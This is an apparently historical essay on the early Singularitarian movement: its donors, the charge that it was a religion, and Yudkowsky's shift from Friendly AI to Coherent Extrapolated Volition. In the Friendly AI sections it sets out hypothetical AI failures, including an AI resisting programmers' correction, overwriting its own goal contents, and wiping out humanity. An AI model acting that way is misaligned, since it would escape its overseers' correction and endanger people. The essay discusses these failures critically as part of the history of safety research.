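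Worley was just as selective in his FAQ for newcomers. He wrote that Singularitarians wanted to find people who could help, not to spread their ideas to everyone. He hoped that some reader would work on the seed AI instead of dying "a starving artist in some gutter". This approach spared the specialists a lot of beginners' questions, and probably some basic objections. The Extropians' list was a better place to hear such objections, because its members had not joined to help build anything.

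The Foresight Institute attracted people who already expected nanotechnology to transform the world. In May 2000 it held a weekend meeting in Palo Alto called "Confronting Singularity". Grigg (2000) passed on the notice of the meeting to the Extropians in *a coming gathering of Senior Associates at the Foresight Institute*. Those expected included Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of nanotechnology, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, and Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had just argued in *Wired* for giving up research on the most dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky rushed out the second version of *Coding a Transhuman AI* in time for the meeting. Sabine Atkins later remembered a session he led on his plan. It was probably at this meeting, since participants could add their own sessions.

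Brian Atkins reported afterwards that the weekend had been great for meeting people and finding money, but he was less impressed by the conversation. He thought most participants knew less about the subject than he and some other list members did, and that many were surprisingly conservative. A year later the Singularity had its own interest group at Foresight's spring gathering.

In 2000, Yudkowsky's greatest fear was nanowar, and the institute's first major donor had written mostly about living longer. By 2005, the Wikipedia article copied in *Yudkowsky* described the main donors as transhumanists and futurists who feared rogue AI more than weapons of mass destruction. That may well have been true in 2005, but it is a poor guide to the supporters of 2000.

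### Brian and Sabine Atkins

Brian Atkins made his money from Hypermart, a company that gave small businesses free web space. Internet News' *go2net Acquires Hypermart Business Hosting Service* (1998) reports that it had more than 60,000 members and was adding about 400 a day when go2net, a larger internet company, bought it in August 1998. The companies did not disclose the price. Atkins, who was 24, presumably received go2net stock, because the companies treated the deal as a "pooling of interests", an accounting method that US rules then reserved for mergers paid for in shares.

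In June 2000, Atkins explained what he wanted to do with his money during an argument on the Extropians' list with a member called altamira, who had chosen to live simply on a small income. In *Are you an extropian?*, Atkins (2000) warned that someone who lived like that might be unable to afford the medical technology that could extend their life. Two days later he imagined a person with $1 million to spend over a lifetime. They could spend it on gardening, or build up enough wealth to "nudge the medical technology forward" and perhaps save their own life and many others.

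Altamira asked Atkins what he was doing himself. Atkins answered that he had given $10,000 each to the Extropy Institute and Foresight, and was now supporting Yudkowsky's research "indefinitely". He hoped to give larger sums as his investments grew. The Singularity Institute was incorporated seven weeks later.

His stated motives were longer life for himself and others, and the Extropian ideal of continual self-improvement. In his answer to altamira, he mentioned neither the meaning of life nor nanowar, the two subjects to which Yudkowsky had devoted most of his effort. He probably paid for AI research because he expected a superintelligence to do more for medicine than doctors could, but that is an inference.

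By the autumn, when Atkins was the institute's director, he was also giving other reasons. James Rogers, a list member, called most plans for releasing an AI careless "to the point of being grossly negligent". Rogers wanted hard limits on the machine's resources until people had contingency plans, and would have preferred to watch from another planet. Atkins replied that within twenty years at most, all kinds of hackers and scientists would be building AIs, probably with no police to track them down. In November another member, Spike Jones, asked about safety measures, including an off switch. Atkins said that the danger was constantly at the back of his mind, but that there were no current plans for an off switch and the institute meant to reduce the risks before it turned the machine on. He believed it could do this because it had "perfect control over the initial conditions", though such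 control is much less useful in a program designed to rewrite itself. He also mentioned a rival project that he thought had some chance of "waking up" by 2003.

Atkins was therefore worried about safety and competitors by the end of 2000, but his messages do not show whether those worries led him to start paying.

In *Introducing another Atkins*, Sabine Atkins (2000) told the Extropians that she was a foreign-language correspondent from Fürth in Bavaria and had moved to the United States in July, the month the Singularity Institute was incorporated. She described herself as a director of the institute and listed her memberships, which included the Extropy Institute and the Cryonics Institute. She did not explain why she supported the project, but her interest in cryonics suggests that she shared her husband's hope of escaping death.

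### Guilt, giving and gratitude

Supporters could immediately have the freedom from guilt that Yudkowsky described under Apotheosis, whether or not the Singularity ever came, because it required only that they try. "All you have to do is try to help save the world," he wrote.

Since activism might mean only waiting for something to do, a person could apparently stop feeling guilty without doing very much. This offer of relief from guilt was more reasonable for someone like Brian Atkins, who was paying for the work. But guilt also prompts people to help the beggar in front of them, and a supporter who felt none might help nobody until the Singularity.

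In October 2000, during a discussion about funding the Extropy Institute, Yudkowsky estimated how many lives a donation could save. He supposed that the institute would spend $1 million before the Singularity and contribute 0.01 per cent to a good outcome. With six billion lives at stake, that would save 600,000 people, or six for every ten dollars. Bringing the Singularity forward by four days would save as many, at 150,000 deaths a day. He doubted that the Red Cross could save another six people with a thousand dollars.

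The arithmetic is right, but the hundredth of one per cent is a guess, and Yudkowsky was assuming that "we win". A year and a half earlier he had given humanity at most a 30% chance, which would reduce the six lives to fewer than two. Samantha Atkins, a software developer unrelated to Brian and Sabine, raised a more serious objection, that it was not at all clear the Singularity would save billions of lives instead of destroying them. If it destroyed them, by the same arithmetic a donation that hastened it would kill people. Brian Atkins replied that by the Singularity Yudkowsky meant a friendly one, but donors could not know that they would get that kind.

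The argument about lives appeals to altruism. Under "Independence", Yudkowsky described giving in a way that would also suit a selfish donor. In his example, Alice has money, Bob has a plan and Carol has the skill to write an AI. Alice gives Bob a million dollars, and Bob hires Carol. Most people would call Alice a patron and expect Bob to be grateful to her and Carol to obey Bob.

Yudkowsky thought all three expectations were mistaken. Alice wants the Singularity for herself, and Bob's plan is her way of getting it, so she is using Bob as much as helping him. Carol wants the Singularity too, and uses Bob's money to spend more of her time writing AIs. None of them has done the others a favour, so none owes gratitude or obedience. Singularitarians, he wrote, "are bound together by shared ulterior motives". He called the arrangement egalitarian, and admitted he didn't yet know how well it would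 work.

Yudkowsky's real arrangement with Brian Atkins was very similar to the example. Atkins had the money, and Yudkowsky had the plan and, he believed, the skill. He may have written the example before Atkins began to support him or added it in the April 2001 revision. Either way, the view that donors are owed no thanks was convenient for him, because he lived on donations.

The example works as long as Alice, Bob and Carol agree about how to reach the goal. If Alice decides that Bob's AI is dangerous, she can stop paying, and Bob and Carol will have to stop or find another donor. Removing gratitude doesn't reduce her power over them, and it gives her less reason to be patient, because a donor with no loyalty to Bob should leave as soon as somebody else has a better plan. Yudkowsky knew that donors could be a problem, and had imagined a board of them losing their nerve just before success.

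He nevertheless wanted more donors like Atkins, his first rich Singularitarian, who lived in Atlanta. He wrote in *The Plan to Singularity* that the safest path required "rich Singularitarians in Silicon Valley". He had noticed that charities typically get 80% of their money from a few large donors, even when they ask the public for small gifts. He therefore proposed to give internet tycoons and programmers the full message, and to try a milder one on science fiction fans and readers of *Wired*. He hoped politicians would stay out of it and television would not make it a fad.

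The Plan also mentions an ethical problem with leaving "the average guy" out of humanity's victory. Yudkowsky considered the problem somewhat moot because everyone would find out eventually. But by then it might be too late to object. He did not think Singularitarians had to consult the rest of humanity about its fate, though he required them to share it.

### "A belief system"

In September 2000, Natasha Vita-More asked whether Singularitarianism was research or "a belief system", politely raising the charge of religion that its critics have made ever since. After replying about building the superintelligence, Yudkowsky told her that the purpose of rational debate was to choose a course of action, not to show "how uncertain you're pretending to be".

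He was right that acting on a conclusion, as doctors and engineers do every day, does not make it an article of faith. But missionaries could also say that they have studied the question, that their course is clearly best and that time is short. The better test is whether any argument or evidence would have changed his mind, and on some points it did. He had already abandoned the plan for an AI industry, and within a few years he stopped believing that superintelligences would be ethical.

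Vita-More's first option, research, was closer to what John Smart was doing at Singularity Watch. J. R. Molloy posted the text of Smart's website to the list later the same day. A "Singularity Watcher", Smart wrote, is "not necessarily convinced (or happy!)" that the Singularity will happen, and just does not want to be caught off guard. This sounds much more detached than Yudkowsky's creed, yet Smart was surer than Yudkowsky that the Singularity was coming. He wrote that the growth of information processing "must always continue to accelerate" because of universal laws, and signed off by telling readers that the universe seemed to be unfolding as it should. Yudkowsky classed such claims as destiny and excluded them from his definition of the Singularity.

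The following spring, on 19 April 2001, the day after Yudkowsky released his draft on Friendly AI, *Wired* published a profile by Declan McCullagh called "Making HAL Your Pal". It began by calling Yudkowsky's life's work "an undeniably unusual pursuit". Yudkowsky replied the same day in a letter, which McCullagh forwarded to his mailing list. He liked the headline but thought the article had too much about him and nothing specific about Friendly AI. He had not attended high school or college, and he wanted people to judge his current work. He did not mind that McCullagh had quoted an AI researcher, and remarked that a distinguished scientist's hostility neither proves nor disproves a theory. He said he tried never to point out that people had mocked Einstein too, because cranks said it so often.

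Critics had also complained that the institute had no code. Yudkowsky replied that it said so openly and was begging for the money to start writing some. This was a fair answer to anyone who accused the institute of pretending, but it gave a sceptical academic little to go on. Yudkowsky had no degree, the institute had no program, and the evidence for his ability and the institute's was a 740-kilobyte document about a machine that had not been built.

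### Buttons and spells

Yudkowsky had foreseen the comparison with religion and tried to block it with the principle of Ultratechnology. He classed anything done by pressing a button as technology and anything done by chanting a spell as magic. He described the Singularity as "something really cool that happens when we press a button", and said that anyone who wanted to bring about Armageddon should call himself an Armageddonist. Supporters could privately believe that the Singularity was the Apocalypse of their religion, if they mentioned it at most once. He expected many "loonies" to break this rule if the movement went public, and wanted other supporters to regard them as posers.

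The rule was practical, not anti-religious. He did not expect a magic ritual for creating an AI to work, but he wrote that he would perform one "in a flash" if he were convinced he had found one.

Critics who call the creed religious usually mean what it promises, not its method, which relies on ultratechnology rather than the supernatural. Yudkowsky called Apotheosis "the true Utopia". He wrote that he could not show an abused child any evidence of powerful forces for good in the world, and could only say that some people cared and that "we're working to create the power". A religious person would comfort the child by saying that such a power already exists in God, but Yudkowsky hoped to build it.

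He offered no assurance of salvation. "It's not a promise," he wrote. "It can never be a promise." In his letter to McCullagh he said he was acting because his actions gave the greatest available chance of success, not necessarily because success was likely. It is unusual for a believer to think that salvation will probably fail and that its failure may kill everyone.

In July 2001 Yudkowsky told the Extropians that anyone under forty had "essentially a cast-iron guarantee" of not dying of old age. The oldest people in that group are now in their mid-sixties. A member who signed as Reason said that the claim was beginning to look like faith in technology, and asked for numbers. Brian Atkins pointed him to Kurzweil's graphs of technological progress and said he considered them conservative, because some trends were running ahead of them. This was only a partial answer, because the speed at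 which machines improve does not show when ageing will end. The guarantee also covered only death from old age. Yudkowsky allowed that his readers might be hit by a truck or "have an artery eaten by goo", meaning runaway nanotechnology. He expected either the Singularity or a catastrophe within a few decades, and in either case nobody would die of old age.

Worley claimed in his FAQ that most Singularitarians attached little or no emotion to their ideas, and so had stopped using the word "belief". He also wrote that they saw the Singularity as about as close to Utopia as possible, and that bringing it about soon would save millions from "an empty death". He is unlikely to have written those words without emotion. He was more convincing when he said that the movement's elite were its ideas and not people such as Yudkowsky, Ben Goertzel or himself, because Yudkowsky had disclaimed any authority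 over other Singularitarians from the start.

In *The Extropian Creed*, dated September 2000, the AI researcher Goertzel disparaged the Extropians, the movement's parent group, as people who wanted to get rid of governments, moral strictures "and eventually humanity itself". Worley soon named him among the best-known Singularitarians, so the movement cannot have demanded much orthodoxy.

Some supporters could laugh at the resemblance to religion. Samantha Atkins, the supporter with the most openly religious temperament, told the Extropians that she had a deep mystical streak, which she mostly fought successfully, and that she had once nearly given up her career to become "the first Sister of the Church of the Holy Nanite". She was also one of the more sceptical supporters, and a month later she asked whether the Singularity would do more good than harm.

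The comparison with religion is a fair account of what attracted people: relief from guilt, the hope of something better than resignation to death, and the sense of having found the one thing that mattered. It is weaker as an argument that the creed was false, because a person can want something for religious reasons and still be right that it is possible. Whether a program can redesign itself into a superintelligence is a technical question. Yudkowsky's own safeguard was to let the judgment "That's stupid" override any ideology. This would work only for people able to recognise their own stupidity, which he admitted was a "high art".

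### Modern versions of the charge

Critics of the Singularity have often had Kurzweil in mind. When John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky for Scientific American in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he introduced Yudkowsky's beliefs about machines straight after mentioning the geneticist Francis Collins's belief that Jesus rose from the dead. But Horgan admitted that an earlier conversation in 2008 had gone badly because he had mistaken Yudkowsky for Kurzweil's disciple, and he now called Yudkowsky "no one's follower".

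The difference matters here because Kurzweil predicts a date for the Singularity. He expects AI to match everything a human can do by 2029, and people to multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with it by 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a sceptical chapter on Kurzweil, notes that he rated his own forecasts 86% accurate in 2010 and that some independent estimates were much lower. A poor record would damage a creed that relied on the trend to bring about the Singularity, but Yudkowsky thought people had to make it happen and might well fail. Yudkowsky's supporters, including Brian Atkins, did use Kurzweil's graphs as evidence, however, and Yudkowsky's own dates for nanowar were no more accurate than Kurzweil's forecasts.

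In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker extends the criticism to Silicon Valley in general, which he accuses of an ideology of technological salvation. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres had made a more specific claim in 2024. They argued that seven connected ideologies lie behind the race to build artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* is a popular account of their argument. They call the bundle TESCREAL, after the initials of its members:

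- transhumanism
- Extropianism
- Singularitarianism
- cosmism, which looks forward to minds spreading through the universe
- rationalism, the movement that grew up around Yudkowsky's later writing on clear thinking
- effective altruism, which tries to find the ways of doing the most good
- longtermism, which gives great weight to future generations

Gebru and Torres trace the bundle back to twentieth-century eugenics, partly through the biologist Julian Huxley, a prominent eugenicist who popularised the word "transhumanism".

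The records of 1999 to 2001 support grouping transhumanism, Extropianism and Singularitarianism together, at least as a description of a social circle. Yudkowsky wrote in the Principles that Singularitarianism came out of the other two. Brian Atkins gave to "extropian/singularitarian efforts" as if they were one cause, and he found that cause on the same mailing list where he met his wife and his researcher.

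The link to eugenics is harder to find in the creed. Yudkowsky prized intelligence above almost everything and could be dismissive of ordinary people, which gives the accusation some force. But he wanted to upgrade everybody, not decide who should have children as eugenicists did, and Globalism ruled out a Singularity for the few. Huxley's career shows where the word "transhumanism" came from, but critics would need evidence from the Singularitarians' own goals to show that they also inherited the eugenicists' aims.

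In a reply in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ozy Brennan objected that Gebru and Torres treat several different philosophies as a single movement. The early Singularitarians' quarrels support this objection. Den Otter, a transhumanist, wanted to suppress AI, and Max More warned against relying on any superior force.

More had himself answered the charge of religion in a reply to the philosopher Don Ihde, part of which appears on the quotation site Great Thoughts Treasury. He denied that most transhumanists expect or even seek a perfect world, and said they want to keep improving this one. He made a partial exception for the Singularitarians, some of whom might be prone to "a kind of magical thinking" because they expect a superhuman mind to transform the world almost instantly, though he added that even they were acutely aware of the dangers. Yudkowsky's talk of "the true Utopia" does fit the view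 More was rejecting. But expecting fast change is not in itself magical thinking. A slow transformation could be just as miraculous for anyone who lived to see its end, and the speed depends on how much each round of self-improvement helps with the next.

Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that More, Vita-More, Yudkowsky and Anders Sandberg, another veteran of the Extropians' list, met online to debate what AI will do.

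## Friendly AI and the loss of trust in intelligence, 2001 to 2004

The creed's supporters trusted a superintelligence because they expected it to find out what is right and do it. Bostrom had argued against this inference in 1998, and Yudkowsky gave it up in stages between 2000 and 2004. He was partway through the change when the institute launched version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI* on 15 June 2001. In it, he argued that designers must build goodwill towards humans into an AI, but he still expected the finished AI to understand morality better than its designers did.

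### What the designers have to supply

Yudkowsky divided the work into content (getting particular decisions right), acquisition (enabling the AI to learn what is Friendly) and structure (making it want to learn). He thought only structure was specific to Friendly AI, because any AI powerful enough to be dangerous would already be good at learning. It could study human values as easily as chemistry, but would do so only if its designers had given it a reason. In 1996 he had expected any sufficiently intelligent mind to search for the meaning of life on its own.

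To explain why an AI has no human motives by default, he imagined someone punching one in the nose. A human feels an urge to hit back because evolution put it there. A young AI might only note that a fist had struck its nose and decide to stand somewhere else next time. To invent retaliation, it would have to work out that the blow was deliberate, that it was aimed at the AI as a whole rather than one of its parts, and that hitting back changes how people behave in future. He argued that complicated instincts do not appear in source code unless somebody writes them, and he said the same of selfishness. Evolution works mainly on individuals, so evolved creatures have goals that centre on themselves, but a designed mind has such goals only if someone adds them.

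Yudkowsky meant this to reassure readers who expected AIs to rebel as they do in films, but the argument applies equally to kindness. He accepted that an AI of roughly human ability would have reason to cooperate with people, who could help or hurt it, even if its ultimate goal was to build a 200-foot cheesecake or exterminate humanity. Once the AI no longer needed anyone, that reason would disappear, and people could rely only on whatever loyalty the programmers had built in. Even a machine that controlled a city's traffic might start running over pedestrians to keep the cars moving, without malice, because nobody had given it any reason to think this was bad.

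The goal system also had to allow for the programmers' own mistakes, and Yudkowsky compared three ways of writing the AI's ultimate goal:

- The AI tries to satisfy whatever its memory holds under the label "Friendliness". It can then succeed by replacing the contents with something easier.
- The AI tries to satisfy a fixed description of Friendliness. It has no reason to tamper with the description, but it will also resist programmers who try to correct it.
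- The AI tries to achieve something outside itself, which the description only approximates, and treats what the programmers tell it as evidence.

He chose the last. In one of his examples, an AI is 90% sure that its description is correct, and a plan has a 90% chance of meeting that description, so the plan has an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of being Friendly. The remaining doubt gives the AI a reason to ask questions. In another example, an AI chooses correctly 90% of the time if it consults its programmers and 50% of the time if it doesn't, so an AI whose goal is to be Friendly should welcome correction.

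This works only while the AI considers what the programmers say to be good evidence. Yudkowsky saw that they could not gain its trust just by telling it to trust them, because dishonest programmers would say the same. If it caught them in a deliberate lie about something basic, it might have to doubt almost everything they had taught it. He therefore wanted programmers to be truthful with the AI and never exaggerate their confidence.

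### A better philosopher than its makers

Yudkowsky no longer expected intelligence alone to make a mind good, but he still hoped to leave the hardest moral questions to an AI. He described a "truly perfect" Friendly AI that would do the Friendly thing even if all its programmers had misunderstood what that was. If a later researcher could have written a better book called *Creating Friendlier AI*, based on completely different principles, the AI would redesign itself to follow them. People would be more inclined to trust the AI's philosophy than its programmers'.

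His actual design had the same aim as this ideal. The AI would study how humans arrive at their moral views and how such humans had produced its own code, and it would correct any errors it recognised in either. He concluded that such an AI could deal correctly with any moral problem that a human could, but warned that he had reached this conclusion only in April 2001 and that it was still very tentative.

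In the revised Principles, dated the same month, Yudkowsky recalled that he had once been sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical, and added in brackets that this was "probably true". The only thing he marked as "unknown" was whether we would recognise such ethics as kindness and love. He also used the sovereignty of intelligence, his argument from humanity's past errors, to explain why Friendly AI had to equal or exceed human philosophy and not just follow a particular kind of altruism.

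It is hard to see why a mind that might equally well want a giant cheesecake would probably be super-ethical. The two texts can be reconciled if "probably" is taken literally. Yudkowsky still thought the old inference was more likely right than wrong, and Friendly AI was a precaution in case it was wrong. He later described his position in much the same way in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, an autobiographical blog post from September 2008, where he recalled that in 2001 he had recommended Friendly AI "just to be sure".

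The institute treated Friendly AI as insurance and still planned to build a seed AI as soon as it could afford to. In its policy chapter, *Creating Friendly AI* marks regulation and the relinquishment of technology with minus signs, and selective support for projects with a plus.

### The flaw in the argument from moral ignorance

The 1990s argument was that nobody knows what is valuable, that a superintelligence could find out, and that nothing is lost by trying if nothing is valuable. Yudkowsky first answered it in *Creating Friendly AI*. He traced the search for a meaning of life to a rule that most people find natural, "Effects cannot have greater validity than their causes." Since nothing had any validity soon after the Big Bang, the rule implies that nothing has any now, which leaves no reason to follow the rule. Yudkowsky inferred that some things might be worth wanting even if there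 was no objective morality.

This shows that the rule defeats itself but not which things are worth wanting, and he admitted to being "slightly shaky" on this part. It still reopened a possibility that his earlier argument had dismissed, that a world without objective morality might contain something to lose.

Yudkowsky examined the old argument more harshly in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, posted on 19 September 2008, where he called his former self "Eliezer1997". He wrote that Eliezer1997 had told people who feared the machine would kill everybody that they must mean either that killing everybody is right, so it should happen, or that nothing is right, so there is no reason not to build the machine.

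The dilemma leaves out the possibility that killing everybody is wrong and the machine does it anyway. To rule this out, Yudkowsky had to assume that any mind that works out what it should do is thereby compelled to do it. He wrote that he had not even thought to state this assumption.

His other mistake was to assign a value of zero to every outcome in a meaningless world, as if value were a substance that such a world lacked. Utilities only rank outcomes, so adding 100 to all of them changes nothing. He observed in 2008 that a world in which everything is equally meaningful has no more effect on the decision than one in which nothing is meaningful. The cancellation depends on the outcomes being equal, which he had not shown. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, posted four days later, he identified the error as an "unconsidered and unjustified equation" of what is right with an argument that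 would compel every possible mind. Even if no such argument exists, survival could still be better than extinction.

A simple inequality shows how much depended on this. Let *q* be the probability that a superintelligence would discover a morality binding on all minds and act on it. If it does, building it brings a gain of *G* compared with not building it. If it doesn't, suppose that it kills everyone, at a loss of *L*. Building it is worthwhile only if

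*qG* > (1 − *q*)*L*.

The old argument set *L* at zero, so any chance of success was enough. If *L* is as large as *G*, *q* has to be more than 50%, and if *L* is nine times as large, *q* has to be more than 90%. People who accept that there is something to lose therefore have to estimate how likely a superintelligence is to be good, which the old argument had seemed to make unnecessary.

Bostrom had pointed out both mistakes in 1998. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* explains why such objections failed to move Yudkowsky. He was skilled at refuting other people's arguments but did not apply the same standard to his own. Because he thought he had shown that the meaningless case could be ignored, he also saw no need to define "meaning" or "intelligence" precisely. When people objected that no one can derive an "ought" from pure logic, he replied that by similar reasoning nothing could exist,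 since things only come from other things. He grouped morality, existence and consciousness as problems too hard for humans, and guessed that the solution needed new physics, perhaps with loops in time. Making the problem look harder also made a superintelligence seem more necessary to solve it.

### A donor who would rather live

Yudkowsky dated his first doubt to 2000. According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, at the time he believed he had proved that if anything was right, building a superintelligence was, so nobody could legitimately object to it. This matches what he was telling den Otter in March of that year.

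Then it occurred to Yudkowsky that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. The easy answer was that in a meaningless world it would not be right to respect their preference. But these people would have a motive to support a rival project, which would start the kind of fight he wanted to avoid. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute and would probably prefer not to die. Yudkowsky did not want to deceive him, and felt that someone who helps you should really be doing what they think they are doing. He therefore began to work out how to write a fallback morality into the AI.

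The timing is plausible, since Atkins was supporting him by June 2000 and the institute's plans included Friendly AI by spring 2001. The scruple about Atkins is also more generous than the principle of Independence, under which a donor and a researcher merely use each other.

Other parts of Yudkowsky's account are less certain. He describes the idea as one that simply came to him, but Bostrom had suggested the same idea to him in 1998, along with a similar remedy, which Yudkowsky rejected. He may have forgotten the exchange, or he may have needed to work the idea out for himself.

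Yudkowsky had given a different explanation nearer the time, in a footnote to *Creating Friendly AI*. He wrote that what "forced me out of that position" was realising that even an objective morality might need some starting content, which somebody would have to specify. Thinking about how to specify a morality let him accept that there might be no objective one, and ask what would be worth wanting in that case. Both explanations could be true if Atkins gave him the motive to start work and the footnote describes the reasoning that followed. But he wrote the footnote within about a year of the change and the blog post eight years after it, so the footnote is better evidence of how he reasoned.

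### Intelligence as steering

Yudkowsky dates the decisive change to late 2002. *My Naturalistic Awakening* begins with a paper he was writing that year about how natural selection produced human intelligence. A reader, Emil Gilliam, asked whether Yudkowsky's plans for AI followed the human mind too closely. Yudkowsky replied that human engineers would probably find a completely alien mind too difficult to build.

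He was also trying to write a science-fiction story about a device that uses some physical effect to force events to lead to a given result. The device is neither a mind nor a product of evolution. He looked for what it had in common with human intelligence and natural selection, which also produce unlikely outcomes. He called all three optimization processes, meaning processes that squeeze the future into a narrow region of what is possible.

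This definition changed Yudkowsky's view because it does not mention wisdom. People who think of a superintelligence as a mind with goals naturally ask whether it might come to see that its goals are foolish, but that question doesn't arise for a device that only steers events. He pictured an AI as a model that predicts what each action would lead to, together with a function that ranks the results. Greater intelligence improves the model and the search for actions, but doesn't by itself change the ranking. In 2001 he had not been sure that a superintelligence could devote everything in its reach to making paperclips. Now he thought it would steer the future toward any outcome that its function ranked highest.

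He then concluded that the AI he had designed in 1997 would "pointlessly wipe out the human species". It would have turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. He did not explain why, but the reason is probably that an AI told to pursue whatever is valuable, and never told what that is, would keep collecting the means to do almost anything.

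A commenter called Roko objected that not every mind is an optimization process of this kind, and that it was dangerous to commit to building one merely because it is easy to describe mathematically. Yudkowsky agreed that humans do not consistently maximise anything. Roko's objection is a good one against Yudkowsky's picture of minds in general, but it doesn't defend the creed's claim that every superintelligence will be good, because one possible kind that would not be good is enough to refute that claim.

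The date of the change is uncertain, since Yudkowsky admitted that he was unsure of the order of events and even the years, and that people who were there had already corrected him once. One commenter on *My Naturalistic Awakening* thought the change had come about a year earlier, and remembered feeling intense relief when *Creating Friendly AI* appeared. The relief was probably about the earlier step, when Yudkowsky accepted that designers had to make an AI Friendly. If Yudkowsky was right that the later step followed his paper on intelligence, it cannot have come before 2002.

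### The decision to stop

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, wrote that he then decided he had to stop and say that he did not yet know how to build an AI. The institute had been asking for money to start writing code, but he now thought he would not be ready even with the money. He found this hard to say because AI researchers respected people who had code, or would have it once somebody paid them, and had no respect for someone still trying to understand the problem.

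He refused to tell himself that he had almost destroyed the world, because that thought would have made him feel important. He also refused to take comfort in never having had a program to run, since he had intended to write one.

Yudkowsky did not give up on AI as the route to the Singularity. In a message of 9 December 2002, he said he would like to see organisations working on human intelligence enhancement, and offered them his ideas if anyone would provide at least $100 million a year. He wrote that the idea was not getting enough attention for that to happen, and that meanwhile "Moore's Law goes on ticking". He might have sent the message shortly before or shortly after his change of mind, as its content fits either date.

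Yudkowsky had argued for pressing on with AI despite the risk because a war fought with nanotechnology or a more careless AI project would be worse. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he answered that being better than the alternatives was not enough, since the best available project could still kill everyone. He concluded that he should have refused to proceed until he knew "positively that the ground is safe".

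This is too strong as a general rule. A patient whose only two treatments are dangerous should still take the less dangerous one. One commenter made much the same point, that the best possible course is still the best even if it can kill you.

Yudkowsky's decision is easier to defend as a response to his new estimate of the risk. Hurrying could score well in the earlier comparison with waiting because humanity might survive or a successor might be worth having. He now believed that his design was certain to kill everyone and leave only idle computers, with no successor. Hurrying with that design would therefore score zero, however much one valued a successor, and even the bleakest forecast of nanowar could not make it better than waiting.

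This reasoning applied only to Yudkowsky's own project. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, commented that Yudkowsky seemed to want an extremely robust solution to Friendliness before anyone built a powerful AI. Legg thought that someone working without a concrete design would miss important things, and that the solution would take longer to develop than the first powerful AI, so Yudkowsky was unlikely to be first. Another commenter replied that there was no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. That is a good reason for one project to hold back, but it doesn't protect anyone if a less careful project continues.

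### Whether the Singularity had felt indestructible

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky wrote that he had once thought the future was indestructible, and that until late 2002 he had not understood "on a gut level" that nature was allowed to kill him. Yet in September 1998 he had accepted the possible extinction of humanity.

Most of the conflict disappears once human survival is separated from the success of the Singularity. In the 2008 post he explained that even after admitting nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, he believed that a Singularity, if people lived to see it, would be "too smart to be corrupted or lost". The 1998 post and the Principles support this. In both, he could imagine the end of humanity but thought of it as a sacrifice for something valuable. In 2002 he saw that humanity could die and leave nothing of value behind.

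He later said that the possibility of superintelligences not being bound by morality had never been real to him, but he had admitted to Bostrom in 1998 that it might turn out to be true. He might reply that he had said it without feeling it, and he compared himself to a teenager who knows that car accidents happen and still doesn't wear a seat belt. Nobody can check what he felt, but his conduct fits the comparison, since he made no plans for the danger after admitting it and turned down the safeguard that Bostrom offered.

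The other difficulty is that he remembered his old position as milder than it was. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* presents his former self as seeing no reason why wiping out humanity should be right. But in 1998 he had thought of one, which was that the superintelligences might have a more efficient use for our atoms. He wrote in 2008 that he found his old work too painful to reread, so he was probably relying on memory.

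### What humanity would want

If intelligence does not supply good goals, the designers have to get them from somewhere else. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed taking them from humanity. He joked in the introduction that an unexpected insight would make the text out of date in late June, then added a note that the insight had come in two days.

Yudkowsky began with the example of a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky called this request Fred's "decision", and an AI that acted on it would give Fred an empty box. Yudkowsky used "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

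For harder questions, the AI would have to predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further in one another's company. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he became that person, he would be horrified by the plan, so the murder is not part of his volition.

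The AI would make this prediction for everyone and act where the results agree. Yudkowsky called this agreement "coherence" and named three things that weaken the case for acting on a prediction. Spread is uncertainty about what a person would come to want. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would be unhappy with a banana and equally unhappy without one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as they are now.

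In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky had proposed a simpler version of this, which would lay the moral tendencies that all humans share on top of one another. He expected selfish wishes to mostly cancel out, because each person's wishes favour someone different, and altruistic ones to reinforce each other. A majority would settle the most basic questions of fairness. By 2004 he had dropped the simple majority and thought that a strong, clear preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60%.

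Both versions keep to Globalism, the principle that a Singularity must be for the whole human race. The programmers' moral opinions would count no more than anyone else's, and neither the first group to build an AI nor its donors could claim the future for themselves. Yudkowsky did narrow the scope slightly. In 2001 he had spoken of respecting the wishes of all sentient beings, but in 2004 he derived the AI's goal from humankind.

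In 1998 he had been willing to let a superintelligence decide whether humanity should die, for reasons that no human could follow. By 2004 he was much more careful, even with the wisdom of our imagined descendants. If there was an 80% chance that they would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we could not understand, he thought the AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but should probably stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. An incomprehensible judgment could thus be a reason to leave something alone, but the AI would need far more certainty and agreement before it acted on one. Under this rule, exterminating humanity on the authority of a higher wisdom would be about as hard to justify as anything could be.

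Yudkowsky kept much of his respect for intelligence. He still thought, as he had argued in the Principles, that present-day people are probably wrong about important things and that more knowledge and thought would correct them. But the minds doing the correcting were now improved versions of ourselves, starting from what we already care about. If there were a true morality that humans would reject however long they thought about it, this AI would never act on it. He would have thought this a serious defect when he wrote the Principles.

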